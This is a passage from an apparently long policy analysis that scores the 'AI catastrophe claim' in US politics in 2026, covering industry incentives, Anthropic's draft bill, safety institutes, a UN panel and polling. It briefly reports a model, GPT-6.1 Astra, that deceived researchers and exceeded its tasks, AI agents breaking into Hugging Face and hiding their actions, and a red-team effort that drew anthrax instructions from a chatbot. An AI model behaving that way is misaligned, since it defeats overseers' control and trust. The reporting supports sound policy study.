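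Anthropic would gain from equal rules in a different way. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its rivals do not have to wait, and a law requiring the same delay of them would remove that disadvantage. American CFC producers wanted equal rules for much the same reason.

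Some critics suspect that the leading AI company is calling for a slowdown simply to stay ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a $30 trillion market. The timing does look convenient, but a compulsory wait would apply to the most capable new models, and Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Depending on how the law defined such models, a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of the leader's advantage.

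Rules could also burden small companies that cannot afford lawyers. According to Lawfare, Amodei responds that the state laws he cites, in California and New York, apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Startups dispute that the exemption spares them the extra work. A large customer might demand the same paperwork from a small supplier.

Firms that test or secure AI systems would gain most directly, because developers would have to hire them. But some of the best-known evaluators, including METR, are non-profits, so they are unlikely to form a business lobby. Insurers could sell cover against faulty agents and break-ins, and require tests before issuing a policy. They could not sell useful cover against extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

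A slowdown would give more time to the many workers who fear for their jobs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes soaring public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That anger is mostly about present-day AI harms, so it would help the AI catastrophe claim only if campaigners turned it into support for rules on dangerous models. A county that keeps out a data centre may also just send it to the next one.

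### Who would pay

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. It estimates that the American buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. This is a larger share of the economy than the railways or electrification took in their time.

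A single one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. The Montreal Protocol cost the United States roughly $65 billion in total in today's money, less than the cost of two such campuses. The comparison shows how much more money is at stake in AI than when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. It is not an estimate of the cost of regulating AI, since testing rules would leave the campuses in use.

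As the five companies spend more than their cash flow, they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, so banks, property funds and private lenders share the risk. Each of these investors has some reason to oppose a rule that might leave a data centre underused.

The American economy depends on the AI boom less than one might expect from the sums invested. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that the buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports, which do not add to GDP. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, he puts the gain at about 0.6 per cent, or roughly $200 billion a year.

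Furman also estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, far short of a recession. He cautions that this is only one model, but it suggests that shareholders would lose much more from a slowdown than the average American would. Just seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

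Governments have a different worry, which is that a rival state will build powerful AI first. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably could not do it alone. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined, but it is much harder to say the same of slowing AI.

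Users would probably lose little at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all and its effect on productivity still appears small. The later losses could be much larger. Amodei said in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, even a delay of a few months would lead to many deaths.

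### What both sides spent on the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, competed over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that this network's side set out to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

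AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. That is a lot for a single industry, but the five big builders of data centres will invest more than that every hour if they meet their projections for the year.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

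The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future then lost their biggest competitive race, after spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The winning Democrat had called Graham "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost, though this may have had more to do with the party's poor results overall than with AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

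Supporters of regulation can evidently raise a lot of money, and in the largest race they outspent their opponents by nearly two to one. But this is weak evidence of an economic incentive, because a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe may not expect to profit.

### Is the warning an industry strategy?

Some critics think AI companies profit from warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decision-making. In 1953, American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new way to avoid regulation, by talking about dangers that may never arrive.

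Kayser-Bril's main example begins in March 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. None of them then stopped developing such models. European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

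Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested in a 2023 essay for Undark that companies have two motives for talking about extinction. It is much cheaper than fixing bias, job losses and energy use, and it advertises the product, because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful. Calo still thought most people who signed the warning were sincere. *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation by Molina Avila (2025), found that OpenAI's public statements present AI both as the answer to humanity's greatest problems and as a catastrophic risk. Molina Avila argues that this emphasis may draw attention away from present harms.

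People in this dispute tend to mix up three claims: that companies benefit from talk of AI risk, that they started it, and that they want binding action. Any one can be true without the others.

Companies plausibly benefited in 2023, when the warnings brought their executives meetings with heads of government. But Kayser-Bril shows only that von der Leyen's positions came after the warnings, not that the warnings caused them. The final AI Act also placed extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which would be odd if the warnings had worked as a diversion. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

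By 2026 talk of AI's dangers had probably become a liability for much of the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised systems that "maybe kill us all". Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. A frightening product may still attract investors, as Karpf's point about the share sale suggests, so such talk could help companies in the stock market even if it hurts them in elections.

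The claim that companies started the talk of AI risk is wrong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about it first. According to Molina Avila's own history of OpenAI, worry about who would control powerful AI was one of the founders' reasons for creating the company in 2015. Kayser-Bril notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 do not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. These omissions show when officials took up the idea, but not where it came from.

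Whether companies want binding action depends on the company and the rule. Leading the Future's donors want less regulation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies also lobbied against California's law on catastrophic AI risks, which lost some of its safety and liability provisions before it passed. Anthropic has asked for binding rules, and its draft bill indicates how strong it wanted them to be.

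### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill represented the framework the company had advocated since June.

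Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have created only a narrow power to block models. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. It also had to threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could have suspended a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

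Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but needed no licence, and the companies they checked could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that such evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably made it even harder to stop a dangerous model, and that it read like business interests winning out over safety.

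The word "imminent" would have caused particular trouble for the AI catastrophe claim, because those who fear loss of control usually warn that a system may behave well until it is too powerful to stop. A government lawyer would find it very hard to prove in court that such a danger was imminent, at least while there was still time to act.

After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws had been "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei went further than the draft in his November essay, where he asked for licensed testers and said that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. The essay offers principles rather than legal text, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants. DuPont, too, first supported only a freeze on CFCs and later had to accept deeper cuts.

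### What companies have given up

If the warnings were only marketing, companies would be unlikely to give up much because of them. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the model's October launch after it ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

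The cancellation cost OpenAI something, but probably not much. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other new models the same month, and it announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that lies about its work would also have annoyed paying customers, so commercial caution could have led to the same decision. The episode is fair evidence that OpenAI will hold back a defective model, but little evidence of whether it would welcome a law requiring it to do so.

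Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, since a six-week delay may be expensive for a company with close rivals and still postpone dangerous capabilities very little.

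### Could anyone sell a safer substitute?

CFC makers could switch to another gas that still kept refrigerators cold. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a narrower system that does one valuable job, such as designing drug molecules, without the ability to act freely on the internet or improve its own successor. Companies could sell such systems, but they would not meet the needs of a buyer who wants an agent to handle a whole week's office work.

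The danger from AI is also more closely tied to the product's appeal than the danger from CFCs was. The chlorine that CFCs released into the stratosphere was not why people bought spray cans. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to improve on its predecessor especially in handling tasks without human help, and that independence also makes a system harder to control. A narrower product would lack some of what customers are paying for.

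A safer general model is a more promising substitute because businesses already have good reason to pay for agents that follow instructions and stay out of other people's systems. Developers could charge more for reliability, and security firms could sell software that monitors the agents. If cheaper safety methods let a company release an agent sooner, the company would want them even if no law required them.

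Customers can judge an AI agent only by the failures that show up in normal use. Two agents might do office work equally well, while one carried a tiny chance of helping to cause a disaster. The buyer could not see the difference, and other people would bear nearly all of the harm. Competition would therefore reward reliability in ordinary use but not safety from catastrophe, unless a law or an insurer required proof of both. The switch to CFC substitutes also needed legal pressure, but chemists could show that the substitutes did less damage to ozone, whereas no test can yet show that an advanced AI will not help cause a catastrophe.

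Waiting periods might cost less than a new kind of AI, though they are not a substitute in this sense. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and data centres could keep running them. Lifland's group estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians, and they are very uncertain. Investors might tolerate such a delay if every company faced it, but it would not give any company a new product to sell.

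### The mark

Economic incentives score 1 rather than 0 because evaluators would gain customers and Anthropic argues that it can compete on safety. They do not score 2 because Merck and DuPont invested in things they hoped to sell, while Anthropic has put money behind regulation. That spending shows that Anthropic wants some rules, but it is not yet clear that those rules would make it richer. A tester could still argue for a 2, since the rule for that score mentions a firm that invests.

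That puts AI level with acid rain, Alar and climate change in 1997, and the first two led to action. The separate note on costs is less encouraging. People could accept the remedies for acid rain and Alar fairly easily, but the companies that would have to slow down on AI are among the richest in the world and have committed to the largest building programme in American history.

The mark for economic incentives could rise quickly if somebody found a way to sell safety. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover AI agents that had not passed a demanding test, and a developer whose models passed might then lobby to make the test compulsory. The developer could charge more for its certified product while competitors were still unable to match it. DuPont hoped to reach a similar position with its new gases.

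## Assessing the institutional sponsors

A company can lose interest in regulation when it launches its next product, so a claim also needs support that does not depend on profit. Hannigan's last condition is an institutional sponsor, which gives a claim legitimacy and continuity. To assess legitimacy, a tester can ask whether the sponsor has a public mandate and is independent of the people it has to judge. To assess continuity, the tester can ask whether its funding is secure and whether it has already outlasted a change of government or leadership.

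Governments, the United Nations, private donors and the AI companies themselves all pay for work on AI safety. In early December 2026 the answers look like this:

| Sponsor | Public mandate | Independence | Secure money | Outlasted a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Partial, since companies control its access | Fairly | Yes |
| US testing centre | Weak, with no law of its own | Doubtful | No | Yes, but much weakened |
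| UN scientific panel | Yes | Fairly good | Unclear | Too new to say |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, from the governments behind it | Fairly good | Depends heavily on Britain | Yes |
| Donors and research groups | No | Good towards government, mixed towards companies | Depends on a few fortunes | Some have, some closed |
| Safety teams inside developers | No | No | At the employer's discretion | Poor record |

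### Britain's institute

Britain set up its institute in November 2023, after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for several others. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), dates from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Labour took power in July 2024, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It remained in place when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026.

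The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is due to receive an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its researchers study whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team that sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

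The institute has no power to regulate, however, and it needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This shows how much the companies trust the institute, but access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created, but the institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain some of their methods and keep the most valuable ones to themselves.

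The institute also has personal and financial ties to AI developers. Ian Hogarth, its chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. The package that gave the institute its extra £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The British government is therefore accepting help from companies whose products its institute tests. These ties don't prove bias, and the institute has published findings that embarrassed developers, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

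The institute has gained the prime minister's attention. Its directors warned Burnham in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He had asked the institute to publish the letter so the public could read the advice as well as his version of it.

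### The American centre

The Biden administration created a similar body, the US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of that order.

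The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

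The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although the most powerful models are American. It has also stopped publishing its research, including reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards.

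In October the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

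Some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both are possible, but the lack of published reports makes it hard to check whether findings have been altered or suppressed. The president has also called concern about AI risk a hoax, which makes him an unreliable patron for a body that might find the risk is real.

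The administration's larger plan relies on the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an accord with six frontier developers and a new Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

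Congress could make the centre's position more secure. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The unanimous vote shows support in both parties, but a committee vote is an early step, and authorising money does not oblige Congress to provide it.

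### The United Nations and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and first met in New York in March 2026. The United States voted against their appointment. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

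Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners together for two days, and Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) shows that people were thinking about catastrophe as it opened. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules.

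Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains that the panel covers, including agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. This breadth gives many governments a reason to support the panel, but it also leaves less room for extinction. Bengio used the release to warn that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

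In September the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel considered careless security the most obvious explanation, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

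The *International AI Safety Report* has different backers. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, while about 30 governments and several international organisations appointed advisers to it. It has appeared under both Conservative and Labour governments, but a British government that lost interest could still seriously damage it.

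These bodies overlap more than they appear to. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. He is highly qualified, and dozens of other experts have to agree to what the two panels publish. But treating the three bodies as independent endorsements would mean counting some of the same people more than once. Their continuity also depends partly on Bengio, much as recognition of biodiversity loss depended on Wilson and his friends in its early years.

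### Donors and the groups they support

Private donors paid for research on AI catastrophe long before governments did. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has made grants in this field since 2015, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has received large gifts from Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and METR are among the groups that depend on such donors.

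No government appointed these groups, and nobody outside them can order them to keep working on AI risk, but they have persisted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has existed since 2000, through several American administrations and a long period when hardly any official took its concerns seriously.

The sponsors' money is less dependable. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a fund and promised large sums for work on long-term risks, including AI. The exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some groups never received the grants they had been promised. A university can also withdraw its support, as Oxford did when it closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after nearly nineteen years.

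The sponsors' independence from the companies is also mixed. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, both invested early in Anthropic. A donor with such a stake may be sincere about the danger and may give the profits away, but opponents can still say that some of the money comes from one of the companies under scrutiny, a charge UNEP never had to answer about DuPont.

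### Safety teams and the OpenAI dismissals

Safety researchers employed by AI developers can examine models that outsiders never see. They sometimes influence decisions. For example, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly. But their employers decide what they may examine, what they may publish and whether they keep their jobs.

On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after news of that cancellation, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

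The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Any company can reasonably punish employees who mishandle secrets, but a researcher trying to keep an evaluator well informed could easily say more than a manager wanted. For this test, though, OpenAI's safety staff are not independent on either account, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty.

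OpenAI's record on continuity is also poor. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Other developers may treat such teams better, but any of them could withdraw its team's mandate.

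Public employment does not guarantee job security, as the case of the American centre's director showed in April. But a public body answers to legislators, who can demand to know why its reports have stopped.

### Copying the ozone and climate institutions

UNEP gave governments a place to negotiate binding limits on chemicals that deplete ozone. None of these bodies has yet given them one for limits on AI to prevent a catastrophe. UNEP had a UN mandate, kept working on ozone through changes of government in Washington, and was not owned by any chemical company. The IPCC has never negotiated a treaty, but governments founded it and approve its summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later.

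People have wanted to copy the IPCC for AI since at least 2018, when France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an IPCC for AI again in October 2023. The UN panel is the closest thing to one so far.

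Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, draws on climate change and biodiversity to judge the prospects of the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure to make credible ones. A panel that fails to balance these needs loses its authority. American opposition is a political problem for the UN panel, because the United States has the leading AI developers and may ignore the panel.

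Others prefer the Montreal Protocol as a model. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, presents the treaty as a lesson for AI. Its summary wrongly states that 198 nations signed the treaty in 1987; only twenty-four countries and the European Commission did. The smaller number is more encouraging for AI, since it means a treaty can start with a few important countries. The protocol's limits on trade with non-members then gave other countries a strong reason to join. An AI treaty might restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way, since only a few companies make them.

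However, the few countries would have to be the right ones. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 twenty nations and the European Union asked the UN for a watchdog with power to verify compliance. The United States and China were not among them, and OpenAI was promoting an American-led alternative. An AI treaty without either of these two leading countries would leave out most of what it was supposed to control.

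A common objection to all these plans is that AI develops too fast for them. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, and AI goes through several generations of models in that time. The *International AI Safety Report* went out of date on loss of control within six months, when the break-ins began. The UN panel has shown that it can work faster, releasing an unedited advance version of its brief on the Hugging Face break-in the same season, but governments had no chance to review the text and commit themselves to it. Speed alone also cannot solve a problem the panel identifies: governments need good evidence before they regulate, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to prevent the harm has passed.

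Private control of the knowledge is a more serious obstacle, because a UN panel without access to frontier models has to rely heavily on what developers choose to disclose. The British institute is a better example to follow than the IPCC, because its staff test the models themselves. An international network of such institutes, if it had a legal right of access to the models, could give a UN panel independent measurements like those climate scientists collect. Britain has taken a small step towards this by offering its institute's expertise to other countries. It also hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

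Industry specialists advised on the ozone treaty, but many came from organisations that were giving up CFCs. Under the White House's idea of a self-regulatory body, AI developers would set standards for products they intended to keep selling and improving.

### Commitment to the claim, and the mark

Some private groups are committed to the AI catastrophe claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute exists largely to promote it, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned on it for years. The public bodies are committed only to AI safety more broadly. Britain's institute studies loss of control and biological weapons, the two main routes to catastrophe, but its directors wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm", not extinction. The American centre could spend the next few years on cybersecurity and technical standards and still be doing its job.

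This matters less than it might seem, because the IPCC did not campaign either, and climate change still scored 2 for sponsorship in 1997. An official body can sustain attention to a claim by investigating it year after year. The risk is that a body with a broad remit can quietly drop the catastrophe claim and continue its other work, with no visible decline in its budget or staff.

The institutional sponsor condition scores 1. That is the score for a lasting organisation with little standing in government, like the private groups, or for one that could soon drop the issue, like the American centre. The UN's AI panel and the British institute do not raise the score to 2, because the United States opposed the panel's appointment and has no obligation to act on the institute's findings. One could argue for a 2 because UNEP was not an American body either, but the United States negotiated through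 UNEP and signed the resulting treaty.

If the arena were the British government, the mark would be 2. The institute there has lasted three years under three prime ministers, its funding is growing, and the current prime minister has repeated its warning in public. But British regulators have no direct authority over the places where most frontier models are built, so even a well-sponsored claim in Britain depends on what the US government does.

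## Comparing the assessment with what the claim has achieved

The six marks rate how well placed the AI catastrophe claim is to gain recognition. Solesbury's three tests measure how much attention, legitimacy and action it has already won. This section still focuses on the US federal government in early December 2026, but it also covers laws from California, New York and the European Union because all three have gone further than Congress.

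### What the polls found

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were. Politico asked how great the risk was, in a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll on whether extinction was likely.

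| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
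| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

So 73 per cent are concerned, 63 per cent see at least a moderate risk, and 27 per cent think extinction likely. The last figure predates the September warnings, so opinion may have changed since, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Someone who thinks this very unlikely could answer "very concerned", because it would be terrible, or "not at all concerned", because they don't expect it to happen. A poll about concern therefore cannot measure how likely people think the danger is.

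Even the Politico figures may overstate how many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. The 17 per cent who called this almost certain gave a far gloomier answer than most AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk in 2023 was 5 per cent. Some respondents may have chosen the strongest answer simply to show that they were alarmed.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. The AI catastrophe claim includes both dangers, but "harm to humanity" is vague enough to cover fraud and surveillance too.

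Few people want development to continue as it is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Politico found more support for a pause (48 per cent) than for continued development (31 per cent). These results are compatible if many people who want a slowdown choose a pause when the alternative is to keep going.

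In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 per cent of people in Britain were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing.

### Why worried voters rank AI low

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In September 2026, only 1 per cent named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Thirty per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration. The poll began a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it may have missed some of the alarm that followed.

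A person can sincerely tell Quinnipiac that AI may threaten human survival and still name a different problem to Gallup. People can worry about both AI and prices, but Gallup asks them to choose the most important problem. Quinnipiac's question also mentions the danger, while people answering Gallup have to think of it themselves. And Gallup asks about "today", which favours current problems such as grocery prices over a disaster that may come in ten years.

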